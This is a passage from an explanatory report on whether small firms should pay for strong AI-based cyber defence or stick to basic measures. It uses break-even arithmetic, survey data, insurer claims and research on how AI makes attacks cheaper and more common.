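A defender deciding how quickly to patch should weigh the risk of a breach against the risk that the patch causes an outage. Suppose an unpatched flaw gives the furniture maker a 2% chance of a breach over the next month, with £2 million at stake. Waiting a week to test the patch then adds about £10,000 to its expected loss. If installing the patch untested carries a 5% chance of an outage costing £100,000, the expected cost of doing so is £5,000, so the firm should install it at once. If the flaw is hard to reach and the chance of a breach is only 0.2%, waiting costs about £1,000, and the firm should test first.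 A defender that can tell these two kinds of flaw apart needs fewer emergency patches. AI can tell them apart only if it has accurate information about the defender's systems.

### Will falling prices remove the barrier?

Some argue that any cost barrier will be short-lived because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

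Falling model prices cut only part of the bill. Suppose the dental chain would pay $150,000 a year for strong defence, with $45,000 going on AI models and their licences and $105,000 on people, including its share of a provider's analysts and the work of installing fixes. Suppose also that the AI part falls 13-fold a year, labour costs rise by 3.5% a year, and nothing else changes.

| | AI | People | Total for strong defence | Break-even loss |
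|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $45,000 | $105,000 | $150,000 | $4.33 million |
| After one year | $3,500 | $108,700 | $112,100 | $3.07 million |
| After two years | $300 | $112,500 | $112,700 | $3.09 million |

Nearly all the saving comes in the first year. By the second, the AI costs almost nothing and the break-even loss has begun to rise again with wages. If the AI had cost $15,000 at the start, the break-even loss would have fallen much less in the first year.

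Cheaper AI can raise labour costs by finding more flaws to fix. Suppose a software company spends $150 on AI to find each flaw and eight hours of an engineer's time, at $85 an hour, to fix it. Thirty flaws cost $4,500 to find and $20,400 to fix. If the price of AI falls 13-fold and the company finds the same thirty flaws, its total bill falls by only 17%. If it searches more widely and finds sixty, the bill rises from $24,900 to about $41,500. Fixing the extra thirty flaws, which were there all along, makes the company safer but requires a bigger budget.

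The level of AI a defender needs also keeps rising. Epoch AI estimated the price of a fixed score, but last year's score may not be good enough this year. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's hardest practice network, which two newer OpenAI models later beat. A defender that had tested such a network with GPT-5.6 Sol to save money would have missed the way in. To find flaws before attackers, defenders have to keep buying models close to the newest, and the price of those falls much more slowly than the price of any fixed level of ability.

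The best counterargument is that AI can reduce the hours of work needed, even if an hour of work gets no cheaper. Patches that took a programmer days may take minutes, and a tool that sorts alerts well might let one analyst serve fifty firms instead of ten. If AI halved the dental chain's labour bill after one year, strong defence would cost about $58,000 and the break-even loss would fall to about $1.3 million. The savings depend on how much checking people still have to do. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 41% of respondents said the need for a person to approve AI-generated responses was an obstacle to using AI for security.

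Falling AI prices also improve weak defence. The World Economic Forum notes that AI features often arrive in updates to software that organisations already use. If an email service adds a good AI filter at no charge, all its customers are safer, but the cheap package is also better, so the break-even loss for strong defence could stay the same or even rise. Cheaper AI will probably make defenders safer on the whole, but it may not make strong defence worth buying for most of them.

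### Who uses AI for security

The widest comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. On 26 October 2026 it released *Businesses increasingly adopt AI for cybersecurity while individuals expand privacy protections*. In 2025, 5.3% of firms used AI to protect their computer systems. The share was 26.7% among large firms, 9.6% among medium ones and 3.7% among small ones. The OECD's business statistics normally leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, so these figures don't cover the smallest firms.

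The OECD's definition covers both machine-learning systems that detect or prevent attacks and AI that checks a user's identity, according to *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection* (Gibson, 2026). A firm whose staff log in by face recognition could therefore count as a user even if its defence is weak. But a firm could answer no because its owner does not know that its antivirus or email filter uses AI. The 5.3% is best read as the share of firms that know they use some AI for security, and the share with strong defence is probably lower.

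Large firms are also more likely to use AI for any purpose, but this explains only part of the gap. The OECD (2026) reported that 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI in 2025. Dividing the security figures by these shares gives the proportion of AI-using firms that use AI for security.

| Firms in OECD countries, 2025 | Use AI for anything | Use AI for security | Security users as a share of AI users |
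|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.4% | 3.7% | 21% |
| Large | 52.0% | 26.7% | 51% |
| All | 20.2% | 5.3% | 26% |

A large firm is about three times as likely as a small one to use AI at all. Among firms that use AI, a large one is about 2.4 times as likely to use it for security, so large firms overall are about seven times as likely to use AI for security. About four in five small firms that use AI do not use it for security, so adopting AI does not by itself give a small firm AI-based defence.

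Use of AI for security is growing, but more slowly than use of AI in general. The share of firms using AI for security rose by 23.2% between 2024 and 2025, which implies a share of about 4.3% in 2024, while the share using AI for anything rose by 42.4%, from 14.2% to 20.2%. The OECD suggests that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT may have contributed to the rise in general use, and a firm may well adopt a chatbot for writing without changing its defences.

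Firms that depend most on computers use AI for security most. The share was 18.1% in information and communication, 8.9% in professional, scientific and technical services, and 2.1% in hotels and restaurants. This fits the break-even rule, since a software company usually has more to lose from a breach than a café. But software companies also employ people who can run the tools, so a shortage of skills in other sectors would explain the pattern just as well.

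The World Economic Forum's figure is far higher, with 77% of respondents saying their organisations had adopted AI for cyber security. The most common use was catching fraudulent emails (52%), followed by detecting and responding to intrusions (46%) and automating security work (43%). The difference is mainly due to who answered. The Forum surveyed 804 senior executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and public-sector security in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. Such people tend to work for large organisations with an interest in security. In one of its comparisons the Forum counts an employer with up to 1,000 staff as small, whereas DSIT calls any business with 250 or more employees large. The 77% is a fair picture of well-connected organisations, but not a reliable guide to the average business.

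DSIT's survey is much more representative of one country. Between August and December 2025, it surveyed random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the national mix. It left out sole traders and businesses with no computers or online presence. DSIT did not publish a percentage for the use of AI in defence, but most of the organisations in its 44 longer interviews said they did not use AI for this. About 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools for any purpose.

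Many British firms still lack some basic defences. About 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had firewalls across their network, but only 47% required a second login check anywhere. Only 24% had technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, against 70% of large businesses. For most firms without all five, the cheapest improvement is to complete the basic package. Nordqvist similarly argues that small retailers may need reliable access controls and recovery procedures more urgently than a new source of alerts they cannot investigate.

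None of these surveys measured how much protection the AI gave. They count a firm that switches on an AI feature and ignores its alerts as a user, just like a bank with a full team of analysts. The OECD reports that 17.7% of firms had a security incident in 2023, up 28.2% on 2018, but that figure covers an earlier period and does not separate firms that used AI from those that did not. These figures therefore cannot show whether stronger defence reduces losses.

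### What respondents say stops them

In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% of respondents named a lack of knowledge or skills as a hurdle to using AI for security, ahead of the need for human approval (41%) and uncertainty about the risks (39%). Insufficient funds and an unclear business case were named least often, each by between 33% and 36%. Respondents could choose several answers. Most respondents' organisations already used AI for security, so money may matter more to organisations outside the sample.

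Small organisations in the survey were also more likely to be short of security skills in general, with 46% naming a shortage of skills and expertise among their greatest challenges in becoming resilient to attacks, against 29% of large ones. Among chief executives who rated their organisation's resilience as insufficient, lack of funds was the most common challenge, at 63%, followed by a shortage of skills, at 56%. This group appears to have included only sixteen chief executives, because every percentage the Forum gives for it is a multiple of one-sixteenth.

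The organisations DSIT interviewed raised trust most often. They wanted to know where their data would go and who controlled it. They also raised cost and return on investment, and some were waiting for firmer regulation. One small administration business would consider an AI security product only if it carried something like an accountant's qualification. The interviews cannot show how common each concern is, but they suggest that lower prices would not remove the trust barrier, because a buyer who cannot judge whether an AI product is safe may reasonably turn down even a free one.

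The OECD also surveys small firms through its D4SME initiative, which promotes digital tools in small businesses. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* reports that time constraints, maintenance costs and skills gaps still hinder firms, although these answers concern digital tools in general, not security alone. The 2026 survey covered more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, but the sample was not representative, according to Portugal Global's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* reports that about 61% of the firms used AI and 22% had suffered a digital security breach. The OECD's official statistics put AI use among small firms at 17.4%, so the D4SME sample leans heavily towards firms keen on technology. Less digital firms probably struggle even more to find time and skills.

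In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) studied firm-level data from 15 OECD countries and found that larger firms use AI and other advanced technologies more, and that the industries they are in do not explain the difference. Education, computing skills and earlier investment in digital systems were all associated with higher use. They studied AI in general, so the finding may not fully apply to security, where how much a firm stands to lose should matter more.

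The four surveys do not show which of the three reasons for weak defence is the most common. A firm that answered "insufficient funds" could have no money, or it could have better uses for it. A firm that answered "insufficient skills" could have tried and failed to hire an analyst, or it could have never thought one worth the salary. None of the surveys included a question about what a firm would do if it were given the price of strong defence in cash, which would distinguish these cases.

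Some businesses have not got as far as considering price. In DSIT's survey, 45% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, and 30% of businesses with fewer than ten employees said cyber security was a low priority for their senior managers. Some of these firms may be right, but a cheaper product would not prompt the others to work out what a breach would cost them.

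## Does stronger defence reduce losses enough to pay for itself?

The break-even rule depends on how much strong defence reduces the chance of a breach or the damage a breach does. The examples used invented figures, in which strong defence prevented three quarters of breaches at the dental chain and four fifths at the furniture maker. Real figures are scarce, and most of them describe something other than strong defence.

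Comparing well-protected firms with poorly protected ones doesn't show how much protection reduces losses, because many firms buy protection after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. (Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files, steal them or both, and demand payment.) In 2018 the future victims had on average 1.3 of four core types of security product, and the others had 1.4. By 2022 the victims had 1.9, while the others still had 1.4. The 2022 figures alone could wrongly suggest that security products attract attackers.

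A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the protection, so the groups should otherwise be alike. No trial appears to have given strong defence to randomly chosen firms and compared their losses with those of the rest. Microsoft has run randomised trials of its AI tools for technical staff, but these measured how well people worked, not what their employers lost.

### Trials of AI assistants

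Employees at a large company report hundreds or thousands of emails a week that they suspect are phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Most are harmless, but an analyst has to check them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts these emails. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second group got the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious at the top, along with its verdicts and reasons. A third group got the emails in the same order without knowing that AI had chosen it.

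Bono estimates that analysts who had the agent's verdicts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. The estimate assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, that about 12% of the emails are malicious, and that analysts skip every email the agent has cleared. Analysts in the trial read the cleared emails too, so Bono calculated afterwards how much time skipping them would have saved. With a less accurate agent and a queue in which 20% of emails were malicious, the gain fell to 3.1 times. Over four fifths of the gain came from skipping emails.

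With the less accurate agent, analysts raised far fewer false alarms but did not catch a larger share of the malicious emails. The agent could also mislead them, since those who saw its verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without AI missed 17%. Bono takes this as a reason not to show people the cleared emails at all, because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. But then nobody would catch the malicious emails it wrongly clears.

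The faster detection measured in the trial would benefit a firm mainly by saving labour. Suppose an analyst who costs $178,000 a year spends a fifth of the time on reported emails. Finding the same number of malicious emails 3.1 times as fast would save about $24,000 a year. A firm with five such analysts would save about $120,000 a year, and a firm with none would save nothing. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the collection it used contained only 11 malicious emails.

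An earlier Microsoft trial had similar limits. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave an AI assistant to some of the people who manage logins and devices. Those with the assistant were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time than those without it.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent more than a year in a working security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network, and built an AI assistant with the analysts' help. During the last four months, analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. They clearly found it useful, but the reuse rate doesn't measure how many attacks they stopped.

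### Basic precautions in Israeli firms

The best evidence that protection prevents attacks concerns cheap measures. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses with more than ten employees. Among 993 firms that knew of a security guide the government had published in 2017, they examined whether six basic measures helped: strong passwords, regular updates, a second login check, protection against malware, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

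In the raw data, the better-protected firms had dealt with more attacks. To get round this, Gandal and colleagues compared firms that said they had fully followed the guide with firms that had not. The guide came out at least a year and a half before the attacks the survey covered, so the firms that followed it had probably adopted many of their measures beforehand. The calculation has three steps:

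1. Allowing for size, industry and use of the internet, firms that followed the guide were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six measures.
2. Their results imply that these firms were also about 5.8 points less likely to have dealt with an attack.
3. If the six measures account for that whole difference, having them lowers the chance by 5.8 ÷ 15.4, or about 38 points.

The firms most at risk were large, had high revenues, sold online and used cloud services. Their chance of having to deal with an attack in a year fell from 80% to 42%. Having more measures in place also seemed to help. Firms of this kind with 18 of the survey's 20 measures had a 58% chance, compared with 81% for those with 13.

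The result depends on the third step. A firm that works through a guide of more than 140 pages is probably careful in other ways too, and if that care explained half of the difference, the measures would lower the chance by only 19 percentage points. Gandal and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too small, because some firms may have followed the guide only after an attack. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5.

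The survey also counted failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the firms that had dealt with an attack reported any harm. If that proportion holds, the 38-point drop amounts to about 3.8 fewer harmful attacks a year for every hundred high-risk firms. A firm that paid $100,000 a year for the six measures would then break even if a harmful attack cost it about $2.6 million. The break-even figure may be lower, since firms find harm hard to estimate and some may not have reported it.

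### Hospitals that invested early, and hospitals that only seemed to

American hospitals have to disclose breaches of patient data, which makes them easier to follow over time. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson summarises a 2014 study with Kwon of 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one, and their spending was more cost-effective once Kwon and Johnson counted the costs of disclosure and the security programme. Investment helped less when outside pressure had prompted it. The study's main weakness is that hospitals that plan ahead are probably better run in general, so some of the benefit may come from good management.

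A larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), covered more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, having more security technology was not enough by itself to prevent breaches. The technology reduced breaches only where hospitals had built it into their daily work, and even there the benefit took time to appear. The hospitals that adopted it largely for show tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller hospital groups.

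Nobody can directly observe whether a hospital adopts technology for show, so Angst and colleagues inferred it from each hospital's characteristics and from how its likelihood of a breach changed over the years. Because breaches helped to define the two groups, the difference in breaches between them is less surprising. Still, the finding is a warning for anyone who expects an AI product to work without changes to how staff do their jobs.

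### What insurers see

Marsh, an insurance broker, asks organisations which protective measures they use and compares the answers with their later insurance claims. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. Organisations whose second login check resisted phishing were 9% less likely to be breached than those whose check did not. The chance of a breach was also 10% lower for each additional quarter of staff computers covered by endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that looks for suspicious behaviour on individual machines.

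If the EDR reductions compound, a firm that went from no coverage to full coverage would cut its chance of a breach by about a third. For the furniture maker, with a 10% annual chance of a £300,000 loss, that would be worth about £10,300 a year. But these are correlations, and a firm that covers every laptop probably takes other precautions too.

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 100,000 policy years of the insurer's claims, where one policy year is one customer insured for one year. In 2025 a criminal group called Akira was behind more than 40% of the insurer's ransomware claims. About 60% of Akira's victims had leading EDR software, but the only ones that avoided full encryption of their files also had a team monitoring their systems day and night. Two thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, when alerts are no use unless someone is on duty to see them.

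No customer of At-Bay's round-the-clock monitoring service, which the company advertises as AI-powered, made an Akira claim in 2025. This is the nearest thing to evidence that strong defence prevents losses. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many customers the service had, how many of them used the remote-access devices that Akira was attacking, and how many firms Akira encrypted despite monitoring by other companies. It also doesn't show how much of the result was due to the AI and how much to the people.

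Insurers' averages are unstable even for the same year, as the figures from three of them show.

| Average claim | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-Bay, firms with revenue under $25 million | $143,000 | $180,000 | +26% |
| At-Bay, firms with revenue of $100–500 million | $459,000 | $314,000 | −32% |
| Chubb, small and medium firms | $215,000 | $142,000 | −34% |
| Chubb, mid-sized firms | $619,000 | $759,000 | +23% |
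| Coalition, all policyholders | about $143,000 | $116,000 | −19% |

The Chubb figures come from Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026), and Coalition's 2025 average and the fall come from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Small firms' claims grew by a quarter at one insurer and shrank by a third at another. The insurers have different customers and define size differently, but a few very large losses also shift the averages. If an insurer pays 49 claims of $90,000 and one of $6 million, the average is about $208,000. Without the largest claim, it would be $90,000. At-Bay's figures for small firms that lost money to fraud are similar, with an average of $208,000 and a largest loss of $6 million. A security product whose customers happened to avoid that one loss would seem to have halved the cost of fraud.

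Insurance payouts understate some losses. At-Bay's largest payment for lost business was $5 million because that was the most the policy covered, and the insurer thinks the true cost was much higher. Customers may never report losses smaller than their deductible.

American listed companies must disclose serious incidents, but few put a figure on the damage. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) therefore looks for it in company accounts. It compares the victims of 338 incidents with matched companies that had not suffered one, from a year before each incident to a year after. Victims' spending rose and their earnings fell, and both effects lasted. Ransomware mainly hurt earnings by interrupting business, while data breaches led companies to borrow and invest in repairs. An estimate that counts only the ransom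 or the first month's bills will therefore be too low. But the typical victim in the sample had assets of nearly $6 billion, so the results reveal little about much smaller organisations, such as accounting firms or dental chains.

### Cyber Essentials

British ministers credit Cyber Essentials with very large effects. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites an NCSC finding that, among holders of the same insurance policy, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022.

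By early 2024 about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In a DSIT survey, 606 current and former certificate holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for 516 organisations that had never been certified. DSIT accepts that holders may have been more security-minded to begin with. About 35% of holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing claims for that group alone would be more convincing, because concern for security was not their main reason for getting certified.

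Most of the evaluation's other evidence is opinion. For example, 82% of holders were confident that the measures protected them, but organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. DSIT also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, who found that the scheme's measures dealt with 99% of the flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The study tested the measures themselves, so its result doesn't depend on which organisations choose to get certified. However, an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws.

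### IBM's $1.93 million

The best-known figure for AI's return comes from IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million and calculates that AI and automation in security saved an average of $1.93 million per breach (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026).

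An organisation makes this saving only if it is breached. With a 10% chance of a breach each year, it would save $193,000 a year on average, a little more than the cost of one analyst. The chance would have to be 46% for the saving to cover a five-person team that watches the network round the clock, which costs about $890,000 a year. Strong defence should also prevent some breaches, which would add to the saving, but IBM's data cannot be used to estimate this benefit because every organisation in the sample had been breached.

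The saving is also uncertain because IBM sells security products, and organisations that use AI for security probably have better staff and newer systems. They may also detect more small breaches, which would lower their average cost per breach. Suppose two companies each suffer one breach that costs $5 million and four that cost $200,000. The first has good monitoring and finds all five, so its average is $1.16 million. The second finds only the large one, so its average is $5 million. The monitoring appears to have saved $3.84 million per breach, although both companies lost $5.8 million in total.

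IBM's average breach also costs more than twenty times At-Bay's average claim of $221,000. The two figures measure different costs, but the gap exists mainly because they cover different organisations. A small firm cannot save $1.93 million on a breach that would cost it $200,000.

### The case for basics first

Insurers' figures strongly support weak defence for many firms. Coalition's customers made 1.54 claims per hundred policies in 2025, at an average of $116,000, so their expected loss from insured attacks was about $1,800 each that year. A perfect defence would save the average customer no more than that, apart from losses the policy doesn't cover. A firm ten times as exposed would expect to lose about $18,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the cost of one analyst. The dental chain's expected loss of $40,000 is far higher than most firms'.

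Basic measures also seem to remove much of this small loss. The Israeli study, the Cyber Essentials figures, Marsh's correlations and the NCSC's work on recent AI-assisted attacks all support this. In 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims, attackers got in through remote-access services, which let staff connect from outside the office. A firm can close many of those openings by updating or replacing a device.

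Adding AI to poor basic security may achieve little. AI can monitor only the machines connected to it, so it misses an old server that everyone has forgotten. It can also list flaws faster than an understaffed firm can fix them, and send alerts at night when no one is there to respond. The hospitals that adopted technology for show and the Akira victims that had good software but no one watching it had much the same problem, though neither study tested capable AI. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more tools and spending are not making businesses safer, because businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as they were five years ago. That argument is weak, since attacks may have grown for other reasons and businesses might have fared worse without the spending. Coalition also sells an alternative, insurance that comes with warnings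 and help during an attack.

### Attacks that the data do not cover

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept that weak defence has made sense for many firms, but they think it worked because skilled attackers were scarce. Attackers did not have time to break into every vulnerable firm, so a firm of little interest to them could leave its systems half-protected and usually avoid a breach. If AI does much of the attackers' work, that shortage ends, and a firm's past record becomes a poor guide to its future risk. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest in stronger defence only after suffering serious damage.

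Nearly all the evidence on returns predates capable AI attackers. The hospital records end by 2013, the Israeli survey covers 2019 and 2020, and the 80% figure for Cyber Essentials uses claims from 2022. Tests on practice networks give some idea of what has changed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that advanced AI systems could exploit real flaws in websites, move through imitation company networks, find flaws that the testers had not planted, and alter their malicious code to get past a machine's defences. AISI's tests on its hardest network suggest that defences that stop this year's models may fail against next year's.

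*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests the effect of AI-based defence by sending the same AI attackers into the same network with and without AI defenders. This measures the difference in break-ins on a practice network. Estimating the money saved would also require knowing how often real attackers try, how real staff respond and what a break-in costs.

Murphy and Stone's argument is a forecast, and only part of it has come true so far. Attackers no longer overlook small firms. At-Bay's smallest customers made 21% more ransomware claims in 2025 than in 2024, because groups like Akira search for vulnerable devices and attack whoever owns them. But the attackers still got in through ordinary weaknesses, as they did in the attacks the NCSC studied in autumn 2026, so the evidence still supports doing the basics thoroughly.

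### Whose returns anyone has measured

The evidence covers some organisations much better than others. The evidence on basic measures is reasonably good for Israeli businesses with more than ten employees, though the survey left out finance, health, education and agriculture. The evidence for American hospitals is extensive but older. Insurers' data cover firms that buy cyber insurance, and At-Bay's cover only those with revenue up to $500 million. There is very little evidence on the smallest uninsured firms, or on water utilities and local councils, where a breach can harm many people besides the organisation itself.

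Nobody has measured the return on strong AI-based defence, for organisations of any size, by comparing losses with and without it. Microsoft's trials are evidence that AI saves labour in organisations that already have security staff. IBM's survey is weaker evidence that breaches cost large organisations less when they use AI. Any estimate of how much the full package lowers the chance of a breach is still a guess.

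A defender can still work out how large a reduction in losses would justify the price. Strong defence would cost the dental chain an extra $130,000 a year, but its expected loss is $40,000 a year, so even a perfect product would not pay for itself. If a breach would cost the chain $10 million, its expected loss would be $400,000, and strong defence would have to prevent about a third of breaches to be worth the price. That reduction is plausible, and the chain could reasonably ask a vendor for evidence of it before signing.

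## What happens to the choice when attacks become cheaper and more common?

The calculations so far took the chance of a breach as given. That chance depends on how likely somebody is to attack the firm and how likely the attack is to work. Suppose the furniture maker has a 20% chance of a serious attack in any year. Weak defence fails against half of such attacks, which gives the 10% chance of a breach, and strong defence fails against one in ten, which gives 2%. Protection mostly changes how many attacks work. The number of attacks depends on what attackers expect to earn and what an attack costs them.

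### Why most weakly defended firms escaped

A criminal who wants money has a break-even rule too. An attack is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the takings is more than the cost of the attempt. Suppose an attack on a small firm would take a skilled criminal three weeks of work worth £6,000 and have a one in ten chance of bringing in £40,000. The expected takings are £4,000, so the criminal leaves the firm alone. In his 2012 work on how attackers select targets, which Murphy and Stone cite, Cormac Herley similarly concluded that attackers choose targets where a break-in is very likely to pay.

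The weakest firm is not always the most attractive target. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that an attacker chooses the target with the highest expected value. A 2% chance of taking £5 million from a bank is worth £100,000, while a 50% chance of taking £20,000 from a shop is worth £10,000, so the attacker would choose the bank.

Attackers can also earn far less than their victims lose, so a firm with a great deal to lose can still be a poor target for a thief. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Money may not have been the aim, as American prosecutors blamed North Korea, whose motive is still unclear.

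Even firms that were worth attacking often escaped, because skilled attackers were scarce. If 20 gangs can each manage 100 attacks a year and 10,000 firms are vulnerable, a firm's chance of being attacked in a year is 20%. Murphy and Stone say attackers were scarce because people had to do most of the work in an attack, the same skills earned a good legal living at software companies, and the police sometimes caught the culprits. The ransomware gang Conti had vacancies that required a lot of training, which suggests that it would have carried out more attacks with more staff.

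Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that run old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. Attackers usually ignored these firms, so after a year without a breach managers saw no reason to raise the security budget, even though no attacker had seriously tested their defences.

### How AI changes the attacker's sums

Murphy and Stone argue that AI weakens all three limits. It can do much of the work, it lets people with little training attempt attacks, and it hides the habits and reused tools investigators use to identify attackers. If AI cuts the cost of attacking the small firm from £6,000 to £300, the attack becomes worthwhile, because the expected takings are £4,000. If it lets each gang manage 200 attacks a year, the chance of an attack on any one of the 10,000 firms rises from 20% to 40%.

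Greater attack capacity and cheaper attacks raise the risk for different firms. Greater capacity lets attackers reach firms that were always worth attacking but that they had not yet got to. Lower costs make it worthwhile to attack firms that were not worth attacking before, and the risk to those firms may rise from almost nothing.

AI also shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. A firm that still takes two months to install an update runs a bigger risk than it used to. For this reason, Murphy and Stone think catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough.

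One objection is that criminals may have been held back by fear of doing enough damage to provoke a government, not by a lack of labour. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do. The alleged attackers of Colonial Pipeline said afterwards that they had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

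The profit calculation also applies poorly to some attackers. In the year to May 2026 the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and it believed that about 75% had links to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* by RUSI, a London defence think tank. A state that wants secrets or the means to cut off a water supply does not need to recover the cost of the attack. States have still been limited by how many skilled staff they have, but AI eases that limit too. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale, without changing their goals much.

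### The break-even loss falls

If attacks double and each package still stops the same share, the furniture maker's chance of a breach rises from 10% to 20% under weak defence and from 2% to 4% under strong defence. Strong defence then cuts the chance of a breach by 16 percentage points instead of 8 for the same extra £55,000, so the break-even loss halves.

| Chance of a serious attack in a year | Breach chance, weak defence | Breach chance, strong defence | Break-even loss |
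|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | £1,375,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | £687,500 |
| 40% | 20% | 4% | £343,750 |
| 80% | 40% | 8% | £171,875 |

When attacks double, firms with between £343,750 and £687,500 at stake should switch from weak to strong defence. For a firm with £500,000 at stake, the yearly cost including expected losses rises from £55,000 to £105,000 with weak defence, but only from £70,000 to £80,000 with strong defence. A firm with £300,000 at stake should still choose weak defence, which would cost £65,000 a year against £72,000 for strong. The dental chain should also stay with weak defence. Its break-even loss would fall from about $4.3 million to about $2.2 million, which is still more than twice the $1 million it has at stake.

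As attacks become more common, the break-even loss eventually starts to rise again. Suppose a firm faces 20 serious attacks a year, and its total loss from a breach is the same however many attackers get in. Strong defence that stops nine attacks in ten would still have an 88% chance of letting in at least one attacker, while weak defence would almost certainly let one in. Strong defence therefore reduces the chance of a breach by only 12 percentage points, which raises the break-even loss back to about £452,000.

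Murphy and Stone argue that it is risky for a firm to wait until attacks increase before improving its defences, even though a breach may cost less than preventing one and there may be nobody to hire. They reason that every firm would then be looking for the same scarce staff, and that improvements take a long time. When attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, the company had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security and had still not met several of the plan's main aims.

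For the firm with £500,000 at stake, adopting strong defence too late costs more than adopting it equally early. If installation takes two years and the firm starts only when attacks double, it misses savings of £25,000 a year, or £50,000 in total. If strong defence is running two years before attacks double, the firm overspends by £15,000 a year, or £30,000 in total. But if attacks never double, it overspends every year. A firm with £300,000 at stake has no reason to hurry, whether or not attacks double.

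### Have attacks increased?

In 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but in late September Martin reported that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts still had not seen a matching increase in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin reports. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined AI tools that security testers had built to check their clients' defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Compared with human attackers working without them, the tools were quicker and more thorough, learned from failure at once, and cost little to run on a large scale. Murphy and Stone had predicted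 these changes.

A firm cannot use a "marked rise" in the break-even formula, which needs a number. The phrase also refers to attacks that used AI, and some of these may have replaced attacks that the same criminals would otherwise have made by hand, in which case the total rose by less. The NCSC's two November statements are consistent if that happened, or if the increase came too late for the annual review.

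The NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks, and this matters more for the choice of package than the rise in attacks does. If the furniture maker does the basics thoroughly, its chance of a breach is 5% under weak defence and 2% under strong defence. If attacks double, these become 10% and 4%, and the break-even loss is about £917,000. Before the increase, when the firm did the basics badly, it was £687,500. Doing the basics well can therefore more than offset a doubling of attacks, and most of this work takes staff time rather than spending on AI.

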